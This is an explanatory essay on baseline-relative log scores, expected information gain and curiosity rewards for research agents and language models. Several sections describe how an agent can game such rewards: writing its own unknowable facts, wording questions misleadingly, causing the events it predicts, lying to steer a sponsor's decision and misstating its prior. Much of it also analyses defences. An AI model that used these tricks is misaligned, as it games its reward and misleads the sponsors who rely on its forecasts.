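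Yiling Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2010 for the logarithmic rule with a fixed number of trades. If the traders' signals are independent given the outcome, like the two hints, honest trading is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by being the only one to depart from it. If the signals are simply independent of each other, like the dose and the patients, honest trading is not an equilibrium. A sponsor who wants several researchers to solve a problem by combining separate discoveries is more likely to face the second case.

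Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami, who had studied such bluffing in 2008, proposed reducing the reward for later trades. If Dora's second trade earned only 40 per cent of the normal rate, waiting would be worth 0.074 nats and lying about a low dose would be worth 0.100, both less than honesty would earn. However, the sponsor would also pay the reduced rate to someone who really does learn something late. Allowing each person only one trade would stop Dora from returning to correct her own lie, but not from waiting for Paul. The sponsor would also have to check identities, and honest traders could no longer update their forecasts.

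The sponsor's budget is safe because Dora's extra profit comes from Paul. He loses 1.39 nats on average when he believes her lie and raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9. The danger for the sponsor is that people like Paul will stop trading, or that everyone with useful information will hold it back until just before the market closes.

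## Can an agent profit from what the baseline cannot know?

An agent that cannot lower its baseline can still ask about things that nobody else can know. Suppose it tosses a coin 20 times, writes the results in a notebook, and asks whether each toss came up heads. Any honest baseline will be one half every time. By reading out its notes, the agent scores ln 2 nats per toss, or 20 ln 2 = 13.9 nats in all, without discovering anything. That is about as much as it would get from 38 experiments like C.

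A better baseline doesn't help, because a probability of one half is already the best forecast for anyone who hasn't seen the notebook. The expected reward D(p||b) depends on how much more the agent knows than the baseline forecaster, whether the agent discovered that knowledge or manufactured it.

Experiment D is a milder case, in which the agent did not create the fact but picked it because few people would know it. An agent earns a far higher score on facts with many possible values than on yes-or-no questions. If an outsider would think all 10,000 values of a four-digit entry in an old ledger equally likely, an agent that has read the ledger earns ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, 25 times the reward for C. The score is the same whether or not the entry matters to anyone.

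An agent that writes its own questions can also profit from their wording. Suppose it asks in January whether tomorrow's temperature will go above 20 degrees. The baseline forecaster assumes Celsius and says 0.05. The agent meant Fahrenheit, knows that the sponsor will settle the question that way, and says 0.95. If 0.95 is correct, the agent expects to outscore the baseline by 0.9 ln 19 ≈ 2.65 nats, although the baseline forecaster would have said 0.95 too if the question had named the scale. Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't remove this profit, because the agent knows which reading will count.

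### Causing the unexpected

The agent may also be able to influence the event it is predicting. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.01 if the agent does not intervene, and the baseline prediction is also 0.01.

| What the agent does | Raw log score (nats) | Log gain over baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the event alone and says 0.01 | −0.056 on average | 0 on average |
| Prevents the event and says 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
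| Causes the event and says 1 | 0 | 4.605 |

A raw score rewards the agent for making the world predictable, whichever outcome it brings about, and here the agent can gain at most 0.056 nats by doing so. Subtracting the baseline makes causing the unlikely event worth more than twelve experiments like C. Even an agent with only partial control gains, since one that can raise the event's probability from 0.01 to 0.3, and reports 0.3, expects to score 0.78 nats.

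In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo write that a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released may encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism "principal-aligned" if it does not reward actions that harm the person paying for the forecasts, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

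Under one such rule, the sponsor pays the agent the negative of its Brier score, plus a bonus of 1 if the product is released. The bonus doesn't depend on the agent's report, so the agent still maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true belief. An agent that has reported a probability p of release receives 2p − p² if the release goes ahead and −p² if it fails, so sabotage never increases its payment. Planning the sabotage in advance doesn't help either, because a saboteur who reports 0 earns 0, while an honest agent that believes the probability of release is q expects to earn q².

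Subtracting a baseline's Brier score also adds a bonus that depends on the outcome but not on the agent's prediction. If the baseline probability of a yes is b, the bonus is (1 − b)² after a yes and b² after a no, so the outcome with the lower baseline probability gets the larger bonus. In a market on a terrorist attack with a low baseline probability, the agent gets the larger bonus if the attack happens.

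A sponsor of research often has no preferred answer and wants the agent to leave the outcome alone. No strictly proper score can guarantee this, because the honest agent's expected reward is a strictly convex function of the probability. An agent with full control can therefore always raise its expected reward by forcing one of the two answers. A sponsor who does have a preferred answer can remove the incentive to sabotage it, but must pay more to do so. With n forecasters in the example above, the sponsor must offer n bonuses, since any forecaster might be the saboteur. Shi and colleagues prove that this kind of cost is unavoidable in the worst case, where a principal-aligned mechanism costs on the order of n times as much as one that is not.

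### When the forecast changes the outcome

An agent that can only state probabilities may still influence events, because people act on forecasts. Researchers call such forecasts performative, and most scoring-rule theory excludes them by assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit version of that assumption to a 1956 paper in which McCarthy supposed that neither the forecaster nor the sponsor can influence the event.

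*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent, and any other leaves it at 90. The next table adds two possible baselines to the example and gives the agent's expected log scores for its best report on each side of the threshold.

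| Report | Risk of death | Raw score | Gain over a baseline of 0.9 | Gain over a baseline of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.7 | 90% | −0.441 | −0.116 | 1.029 |
| Just above 0.7 | 20% | −1.035 | 0.829 | −0.534 |

Under the raw score, the agent does best to report exactly 0.7, and most of the patients die. A baseline of 0.9 reverses the incentive, and most of them survive, while a baseline of 0.2 strengthens the incentive to report 0.7. The baseline-relative score favours whichever outcome the baseline gave a low probability. The proof that subtraction preserves honesty assumes that the agent's report doesn't affect the baseline's expected score, but here it does.

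Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the general problem, in which a report p results in a probability f(p). They call a report honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that f(p) = p. For every strictly proper score, they find cases in which the only fixed point does not have the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about f, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the range.

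For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the size of the error is easy to calculate. If the best report lies between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) measures how strongly the report affects the probability. Subtracting a baseline replaces the ½ with b. Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, so that the honest report is 0.4. Under the raw score, the agent reports 0.35, which makes the outcome a little more predictable. Against a baseline of 0.2 it reports 0.5, although the resulting probability is only 0.425. Against a baseline of 0.4 it reports 0.4, so a baseline at the fixed point makes honesty optimal again. This works only while the agent's influence is weak. If f(p) = 0.16 + 0.6p, the honest report is still 0.4, but an agent facing a baseline of 0.4 does best to report 1.

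Oesterheld and colleagues show that a sponsor who knows a limit on the agent's influence can design a score for yes-or-no questions that makes the error as small as desired. But such scores reward accuracy very unevenly, and may make accuracy near two thirds enormously more valuable than accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best report under the Brier score was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers another class of scores for yes-or-no forecasts, in a model that includes audits.

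Honest forecasts may still be harmful. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run influences whether customers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all prove accurate. Under the raw log score, the 10 and 90 per cent forecasts score the same on average. Against a baseline of 10 per cent, the 90 per cent forecast scores 1.76 nats on average and the 10 per cent forecast scores zero, so the agent has a reason to start the run.

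The problem arises because the agent chooses its report and the resulting probability together. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore discuss training methods that repeatedly adjust the report to match the probability, treating the probability as fixed at each step. Under suitable conditions, these methods converge to a fixed point without selecting for the most profitable one, but that point may still be the bank run.

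### Rivals with the same information

When a sponsor asks in advance what would happen under each possible action and uses the forecasts to choose one, the agent has another opportunity to mislead. In an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson repeats, one action leads to a good result half the time and the other a quarter of the time. If the agent reports both honestly, the sponsor chooses the better action and the agent's expected log score is −0.693. If the agent claims that the better action succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the sponsor chooses the worse one and the agent's expected score rises to −0.562. Nobody can check the false forecast, because the sponsor doesn't take that action. Subtracting a fixed baseline of one half doesn't change the 0.131 nats that the agent gains by lying.

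Hudson's solution is to ask at least two agents and score them with a competitive rule like Metaculus's Peer score, applied only to the action the sponsor takes. If all the agents know the true probabilities and report them, each expects a score of zero whatever the sponsor does. A more predictable outcome raises every agent's raw score equally, so none gains by steering the sponsor towards it.

The sponsor must also judge each action by the most favourable forecast that any agent gives it. Hudson uses this rule to show that no lie that changes the decision can survive in equilibrium. If one agent exaggerates the prospects of a poor action and the sponsor takes it, another agent can outscore the first by forecasting that action correctly, which leaves the decision unchanged. If all the agents understate the prospects of the best action, any of them can outscore the rest by forecasting it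 correctly, because the sponsor will then choose it. So in every equilibrium the sponsor takes the best action and all the agents forecast its result honestly. They gain nothing by lying about the other actions, though small errors in those forecasts don't lower their scores. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive scores of this form can achieve this result.

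Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the action taken, because they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off. When Hudson trained a model against a copy of itself, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different versions of a model reduced manipulation that the model had already learned, and did so faster than training in which its forecasts had no influence on the decision.

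The assumption that all the agents know the true probabilities is essential. Suppose both agents know that treatment A works 90 per cent of the time. Treatment B works 10 per cent of the time, but only one agent knows this, and the other believes it works 95 per cent of the time. A sponsor who follows the most favourable forecast chooses B, and the better-informed agent earns 2.38 nats. If the sponsor averages the forecasts instead, honest reports lead to A and the better-informed agent earns nothing. But that agent can claim that A works only 10 per cent of the time, which lowers A's average to 0.5, below B's 0.525. The sponsor then chooses B, and the agent earns 2.38 nats. Hudson leaves agents with different information to future work, although the experiment with slightly different versions suggests that small differences need not cause dishonesty.

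Differences in power between agents cause a similar problem. Hudson's agents can influence the outcome only through the sponsor's decision. If one of them can also cause an event to which its rivals give a probability of 0.01, it can outscore them by 4.6 nats. Competition also does not prevent the notebook trick, because a rival that has not seen the notes can only guess.

### What each defence catches

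A sponsor can defend against these tricks by changing what the baseline forecaster knows, who chooses the questions, or what counts as a good question, but no single change stops all of the tricks.

| Defence | Notebook of coin tosses | Looked-up fact | Misleading wording | Event the agent causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the baseline forecaster the agent's records | Caught if the records are complete | Caught | Caught if the records show the intended meaning | Caught only if the records show the plan |
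| Have someone else draw the questions | Caught | Caught only if the agent cannot look up the answer afterwards | Caught | Caught only if the agent cannot act afterwards |
| Require outcomes the agent cannot affect | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Test the claimed regularity on new cases | Caught | Caught unless the agent can look up every case | Caught if the baseline forecaster learns from earlier cases | Missed if the agent can repeat the act |
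| Pay by the usefulness of the answer | Caught | Caught if the fact is useless | Caught if the answer is useless | Missed if the warning is useful |

If the baseline forecaster has the agent's records, it will also predict every toss from the notebook, and it will say 0.99 in experiment D after reading the archive file. But if the records include the agent's conclusions, the baseline in C rises to 0.9 and the agent scores nothing for its discovery. The sponsor therefore has to hand over the documents and data without the agent's analysis, which rewards reasoning from shared evidence but not the work of collecting it. The forecaster may also have less computing time than the agent. An agent that calculates the ten-millionth digit of π gains ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats over a forecaster that has the same formula but no time to use it. The agent can also leave a secret out of its records, or wait until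 the sponsor has fixed the baseline before deciding to cause an event.

If someone else draws the questions, the agent cannot ask about its own notebook or plant a misleading phrase. RLP's random choice of tokens is a similar safeguard. However, the sponsor loses the agent's judgement about which questions are worth asking. If the agent has knowledge like that in C about one question in ten, and can only match the baseline on the rest, its average gain falls from 0.368 to 0.037 nats per question. As a compromise, the agent could name a subject and describe the pattern it expects, and the sponsor could then draw the individual cases.

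Outcomes that are already settled are the safest from tampering, but they are also the easiest to look up. Asking about future events prevents lookup but may let the agent change the outcome. Tampering is harder to define in experiments, because an experimenter always intervenes. Heating a sample until it melts is legitimate if the instructions say so, and a baseline forecaster who has read them will expect it to melt. To prevent secret tampering without excluding experiments, the sponsor can require a written procedure, give it to the baseline forecaster, and have someone other than the agent carry it out.

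If the agent claims to have found a regularity, the sponsor can test it on cases the agent has not seen. Knowing 20 past tosses does not help predict the next 20, so an agent that keeps claiming 99 per cent certainty will lose an average of 1.61 nats per toss. An agent that uses the structure in C will continue to earn an average of 0.368 nats per case while the baseline remains at one half. The new cases must come from a source the agent does not control, because the author of a program that generates apparently random bits from a secret starting number could predict as many new cases as the sponsor requested. This defence also excludes discoveries about events that happen only once.

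The sponsor can weight the baseline-relative score by how useful the answer is, as long as it fixes the weight in advance. With a weight of zero, the notebook earns the agent nothing. The sponsor might base the weight on how much the answer would change a decision or improve forecasts on a list of other questions. A looked-up fact that is useful by this measure may deserve payment, but if the sponsor could have searched the archive itself, the fair price is the cost of the search. Weighting by usefulness does not protect against an agent that causes the events it predicts. A warning that a warehouse will burn down is valuable to its insurer even if the agent giving the warning intends to start the fire.

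## Is improvement over a baseline the same as expected information gain?

A sponsor who wants to weight questions by their usefulness could estimate how informative each experiment is likely to be. Statisticians have had a formula for this, called expected information gain, since the 1950s. It is easy to confuse with the baseline-relative log score because the two are so similar. RLP, for example, calls its reward information gain. The two quantities are equal when the baseline is the agent's own earlier forecast, but they can rank experiments in opposite orders when the baseline is somebody else's.

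Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, devised the formula for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. It starts from the experimenter's prior, which is the probability they give each hypothesis beforehand. If θ is the hypothesis and y the result, the expected information gain is

H(θ) − the average of H(θ | y),

where H(θ | y) is the entropy that remains once the experimenter has seen y and updated by Bayes' rule.

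Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, and an experiment gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The entropy starts at 0.693 nats. A positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.9 and a negative result lowers it to 0.1. Either way, the entropy falls to 0.325 nats, so the expected information gain is 0.368 nats.

*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, shows that this quantity is also the average KL divergence of the updated belief from the prior, and the mutual information between hypothesis and result. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can exchange θ and y:

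H(y) − the average of H(y | θ).

The first term is the experimenter's uncertainty about the result. The second is the noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if they knew whether the hypothesis was true. A fair coin toss starts with 0.693 nats of uncertainty, all of it noise, so its expected information gain is zero. An obvious outcome has almost no uncertainty at the start. The formula therefore gives no reward for experiments like A and B, even without an outside baseline.

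A single result can leave the experimenter less certain than before. If a hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and a yes raises its probability to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. The experimenter has still learned something, since the divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.511 nats. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) explains that the reduction in entropy and the divergence are equal when averaged over the possible results. Here both averages are 0.146 nats.

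### Why the log score?

Entropy is only one measure of uncertainty, and Lindley did not derive his criterion from decision theory. Bernardo (1979) supplied that derivation in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. He observes that scientists seldom have a clear idea of what a result will be worth, so he treats the scientist's decision as the choice of which probabilities to report. The utility of the report is then a score. A blog post with the same title goes through the proof that a strictly proper, smooth and local score must be a multiple of the log score, plus a term that doesn't depend on the report. A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to what turned out to be true.

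McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short derivation of the same kind, which he credits to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Let f(x) be the score for having given probability x to the actual outcome, and let there be at least three outcomes with true probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. An honest report can have the best expected score only if moving a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, which requires

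p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂).

This has to hold for all probabilities, so xf′(x) is constant and f(x) is a multiple of ln x plus a constant. With only two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every score is local and the argument doesn't rule out scores other than the logarithm.

According to the blog post, locality is harder to justify than propriety. McCutcheon defends locality with an experiment in which somebody tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die, if rolled, would show a six with probability one third, and Beatrice thinks one half. The coin lands heads. The Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.14 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. They tie under the log score. *Justification of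 Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) derives the log score differently, from a requirement on how processing data may change the benefit of extra information.

### A forecaster against its earlier self

Bernardo's scientist values an experiment by how much better their best report will score afterwards than it would have scored before. That is a baseline-relative score whose baseline is the scientist's own earlier forecast. The same reasoning applies to any evidence e about any outcome y. Before seeing e, the agent forecasts p(y), and afterwards it forecasts p(y | e). Once it has seen e, its expected lead over its earlier forecast is the KL divergence between the two. Averaged over the evidence it might see, the lead is

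the average of D(p(y | e) || p(y)) = H(y) − the average of H(y | e),

which is the mutual information between evidence and outcome. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves this as a statement about the "value of information" under the log score. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) draws the consequence for forecasters, that adding a variable to a model helps only as far as it raises the mutual information.

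Other proper scores give their own measures of expected gain. Under the Brier score, the experiment described above improves the expected score for the hypothesis from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. But the Brier score lacks the log score's symmetry. If the hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, learning the result improves the expected Brier score for the hypothesis by 0.035, while learning whether the hypothesis is true improves the expected score for the result by 0.058. Under the log score, both gains are 0.146 nats.

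A sponsor can pay for this improvement only if someone eventually learns y. Many hypotheses are never settled, so neither forecast can be scored. The agent can still inflate its pay by making a deliberately bad first forecast.

### Whose information?

The equality no longer holds with an outside baseline. Suppose the sponsor's baseline for the result in the example is 0.5. Ivan doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true, so he also forecasts 0.5 and earns nothing, yet he expects to learn 0.368 nats from the experiment. Kate already knows that the hypothesis is true, so she forecasts 0.9. She earns 0.368 nats on average but learns nothing about the hypothesis.

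Kate's reward measures an information gain for whoever holds the baseline, not for Kate. On average, someone who knows the hypothesis outscores someone who doesn't by the mutual information between the hypothesis and the result, which is also how much the baseline holder expects to learn by watching the result. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that mutual information can be written in two orders, which are equal but have distinct interpretations. One is how much the sponsor learns about the hypothesis from the result, and the other is Kate's advantage in predicting the result.

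The equality holds only on average. If the sponsor's prior is 0.1, the baseline probability of a yes is 0.18. Kate's expected score is 1.238 nats if the hypothesis is true and 0.025 if it is false. Weighted by the sponsor's prior, these average 0.146, which is the sponsor's expected information gain. A discovery that overturns the sponsor's opinion therefore scores about fifty times as much as one that confirms it.

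The sponsor learns as much from the experiment whether Ivan or Kate runs it, so Kate's extra pay is for what she knew beforehand. A sponsor who wants to pay Ivan for learning can let him see the first result and then score his forecast of a second draw from the same source. After a yes, he gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.9, so he expects another yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Against a baseline that is still 0.5, he earns ln 2 − H(0.82) = 0.222 nats on average. He earns the same average if the first draw is a no. The next table continues the series with the baseline fixed.

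| Draw | Ivan's expected score (nats) | What he expects to learn about the hypothesis (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.368 |
| Second | 0.222 | 0.146 |
| Third | 0.285 | 0.083 |
| Fourth | 0.327 | 0.041 |

Each row adds up to 0.368 because Ivan's score is ln 2 minus his uncertainty about the result, and his information gain is that same uncertainty minus the noise. Anything that makes the result less predictable for him lowers his score and raises his information gain by the same amount. McCutcheon describes a weather forecaster as wanting to minimise the information that tomorrow's weather will bring, because "the less he learns tomorrow, the more he knows today". An experimenter choosing where to look wants to maximise the information that the result will bring.

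An agent that maximised its own information gain would therefore have no reason to run experiment C after finding the structure, because only noise remains, or experiment D after looking up the fact. It would have had reason to run C before finding the structure, when a baseline-relative score would have given it no reward.

Kate's expected score depends on whether the sponsor updates the baseline. If the sponsor keeps it at 0.5, she expects to score 0.368 nats on every draw, however many there are. If the sponsor updates it after each result, as Ivan updates his forecasts, her expected score falls to 0.146 on the second draw and 0.083 on the third. Her total can then never exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which was the sponsor's initial uncertainty about the hypothesis. Updating the baseline thus rewards each discovery only once, but it gives Ivan nothing if he and the sponsor start with the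 same beliefs and see the same results.

### Rewards for curiosity

Computer scientists have built several similar rewards to make machines explore without a teacher. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 scheme comes closest to the case of Kate and a learning baseline. He describes it in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). Either of two modules in one system can propose an experiment, written as a small program, and bet on its result. The other module can refuse the bet or accept it by predicting a different result. If it accepts, the system runs the program and the loser's stake goes to the winner. Schmidhuber writes that what the opponent already knew provided the "subjective baseline for novelty". *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) describes each module as trying to find an experiment on which the other agrees about the procedure but disagrees about the outcome.

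The modules don't bet on obvious outcomes, because they agree about them, and neither can expect to profit from betting on a fair coin. A module that has found a real regularity can win bets against the other until the other learns it too. The scheme is weak because a module can refuse a bet. A sensible opponent may treat the offer as evidence that the proposer has better information. If it always refuses, the proposer gets no reward for its discoveries.

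Schmidhuber's related idea of learning progress uses the agent's own past performance as the baseline, as does Absolute Zero's original definition of the proposer's reward. The agent gets a reward when learning improves its predictions or its ability to compress what it has seen, so it gets nothing for coin tosses or obvious outcomes. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (2022) describes a version in which one network designs yes-or-no experiments and gets a reward when the results surprise a second network. The reward is largest when a result overturns a belief the second network held confidently, and small when that network was unsure and stays unsure.

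Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an idealised agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Its reward was in effect the entropy of what it was about to see, H(y), with no noise term subtracted. In a deterministic world this equals the information gain, since somebody who knew the rules would face no uncertainty. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that agents rewarded for entropy and agents rewarded for information gain both explore optimally in the long run in any deterministic computable world. In a random world they behave differently. Orseau said in an interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that his first agent may become addicted to noise and stare at a detuned television screen forever.

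Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced the entropy with the expected KL divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after, and showed that the new agent does not count noise as information. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of software demonstrations, compares the two agents in a grid world where a tile next to the starting point emits random signals. The entropy-seeking agent stays and watches the tile, while the information-seeking agent explores.

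The next table applies these rewards to Ivan's experiment. Learning progress is the expected improvement in his log score for the following draw.

| Reward (nats) | First draw | Second draw | Fair coin | Obvious outcome (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score relative to baseline | 0 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of the result | 0.693 | 0.471 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Information gain about the hypothesis | 0.368 | 0.146 | 0 | 0 |
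| Learning progress | 0.222 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |

An entropy-seeking agent is indifferent between the first draw and a coin toss. After one draw it prefers the coin, and that preference grows stronger as it learns more about the hypothesis.

### Bayesian surprise

Expected information gain is an average that the agent can compute before the experiment. Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after one actual result. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian surprise to guide AutoDS, a system that explores datasets without a research question. AutoDS has a language model propose a hypothesis, write code to test it on the data and read the results. To measure the model's belief, AutoDS asks it several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the results. If k of n answers are yes beforehand and m of n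 afterwards, the average belief goes from (1 + k)/(2 + n) to (1 + k + m)/(2 + 2n).

The search counts a surprise only if the belief reaches or crosses one half, and every surprise counts as 1, whatever its size. An obvious hypothesis that the data confirm earns nothing. But the threshold also means that a small change in belief can earn the full reward when a larger one earns nothing. With ten answers each time, a model that goes from five yeses to six is rewarded, though its belief rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, while a model that goes from six yeses to ten gets no reward for a rise from 0.58 to 0.77.

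With GPT-4o and a budget of 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, the system found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods using the same reward. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in scientific fields to judge the hypotheses. They found 67 per cent of the hypotheses surprising when the search used Bayesian surprise, which measures the change in the model's belief, against 11 per cent when the search asked the model whether it was surprised and 21 per cent when it asked whether the hypothesis was useful.

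The judges rated hypotheses from the Bayesian-surprise search useful about as often as those from the other searches (79 per cent, against 78 to 80 per cent). Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that usefulness is too vague to measure. It could also be that surprising findings are no more useful than others.

Noise can earn this reward in a different way. The model learns nothing on average from a coin toss, but a chance pattern in a small dataset can overturn its belief as easily as a real one. A search through 500 hypotheses that keeps the surprising ones will collect such patterns. Annotators found about 98 per cent of a sample of 175 experiments valid and correctly coded, but this doesn't show how many of the findings would hold in new data.

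The baseline is the language model's prior, so a finding can count as a surprise even if every specialist already knows it. Agarwal and colleagues accept this as a simplifying assumption and expect the models' knowledge to approach that of humans. They use the reward only to steer a search, not to train the model, so the model cannot learn from this reward to misreport its beliefs.

### Language models that choose their questions

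Several groups have tested information gain on Twenty Questions, where the hypothesis is the identity of a hidden person, animal or thing. In *BED-LLM* (2025), Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues have a model list people who fit the answers so far, suggest questions, and estimate how each person on the list would answer. The program then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In their illustration, the hidden person is a man born in the twentieth century. The figures, in bits, are invented.

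| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if one knew the man | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

A difficulty reward that peaks at even odds would pay almost as much for the question about metal as for the one about Europe.

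Choosing questions by information gain raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask, and did not lower it in any setting Choudhury and colleagues tested. BED-LLM is slow because it queries the model many times before each question. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, by rewarding it for informative questions, so that it can later ask them without calculating information gain. In their tests, the trained model played a game in 39 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for BED-LLM. With this small model, BED-LLM did only modestly better than the untrained model with reasoning switched on, and in some categories it did worse than the untrained model without reasoning.

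Kriz and colleagues compare two ways of computing the reward. The realized reward for a question is

ln [p(answer | hidden animal) / p(answer | answers so far)].

The reward is a baseline-relative log score that measures how much better someone who knows the hidden animal can predict the answer than someone who has only followed the game. The expected reward is the average of this score over the possible hidden animals and the answers each might give, so it equals the expected information gain.

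The difference matters because lucky guesses earn large realized rewards. Suppose there are 200 equally likely animals and the model opens with "Is it a horse?" This question earns ln 200 = 5.3 nats one time in 200 and 0.005 otherwise, for an average of 0.031. A question that splits the animals in half earns 0.693 every time. With realized rewards, a training run that includes the lucky game will favour the worse question until other games correct for it.

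Training on expected rewards gave better results with animals than training on realized rewards. The model trained on expected rewards gained 0.330 nats per question and found the animal in 43.3 per cent of games, compared with 0.290 nats and 34.0 per cent for the model trained on realized rewards. Expected rewards also did better for plants and countries. For celebrities, which neither model had trained on, the model trained on realized rewards did better, solving 23.3 per cent of games against 17.3 per cent. The percentages are consistent with 150 games per model in each category, in which case the gaps would be 14 games for animals and 9 for celebrities. The error bars cover repeated rounds of play but not repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the results depend on luck in training. Kriz and colleagues say the comparison does not prove that noise in the realized reward is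 the only cause of the difference.

They also trained a version of the model on questions about diseases and tested it in simulated medical interviews, where it asked GPT-5, playing the patient, five questions. A separate GPT-5 then made the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent in 95 dermatology cases (four more correct diagnoses) and from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent in 92 cases from other specialties (five more).

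A model rewarded for the immediate information gain of each question can pass over a question that would make later ones informative. Kriz and colleagues built an artificial example with 32 diseases and three sets of tests, only one of which works for a given patient. One further test reveals which set works but has zero immediate information gain, because it reveals nothing about the disease. A model trained on immediate gain avoided this test and identified the disease after five tests in 30.2 per cent of cases. A model rewarded for the gain over two steps learned to take it first and reached 75.0 per cent. In Twenty Questions, looking ahead made little difference, adding at most about 0.012 nats per question.

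### Wrong priors and false ones

Expected information gain depends on the prior, and different priors can reverse the ranking of two experiments. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates this with two tests for a medical condition. Suppose the first test never misses the condition but gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy people, and the second never gives a false alarm but misses 20 per cent of cases. If the prior probability of the condition is 0.1, the expected gain is 0.143 nats for the first test and 0.229 for the second. At a prior of 0.9, it is 0.229 for the first and 0.143 for the second.

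Language models often have poor priors. Choudhury and colleagues found that models put far too much probability on a few candidates, and that even GPT-4o regularly suggested people who didn't fit the answers it had already received. The researchers had to discard those candidates and give the rest equal weight.

Kriz and colleagues measured the effect of a bad prior by training one model on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals. For the second model, "Is it a mammal?" had an information gain of about zero during training, though it is an excellent question when the hidden animal could be anything. When they tested both models on all kinds of animals, the first gained 0.330 nats per question and solved 41.3 per cent of games, while the second gained 0.245 nats and solved 16.7 per cent. The second model had also trained only on games with mammals, so the prior may not explain the whole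 difference.

The worst case is an agent that is confident and wrong. Suppose the hypothesis in Ivan's experiment is true, but he gives it a probability of 0.01. He expects to learn 0.017 nats from the experiment, less than a twentieth of what he would expect if he were undecided, so he will probably skip the experiment that would correct him most. The result would actually raise the log of the probability he gives to the truth by 1.69 nats on average. Kate, who knows that the hypothesis is true, would expect to gain the same 1.69 nats if she were scored relative to his forecast, so she would seek out the experiment.

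An agent can also misstate its prior to increase its pay. If the sponsor pays for expected information gain, an agent that is 99 per cent sure of a hypothesis can claim to be undecided and collect 0.368 nats instead of 0.017. Keeping records won't expose this. Hypotheses with a stated probability of 0.5 should turn out true about half the time, and the agent can make that happen by wording half of them negatively. A forecaster who claims knowledge it lacks will lose money when the results come in, but there is no such penalty for claiming ignorance.

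The sponsor can avoid both problems by using its own beliefs to calculate the gain, much as Kriz and colleagues use a fixed list of animals instead of asking the model what it believes. The agent then has nothing to misreport. But the archive fact in experiment D would be worth more than the structure in C, by exactly as much as under the baseline-relative score.
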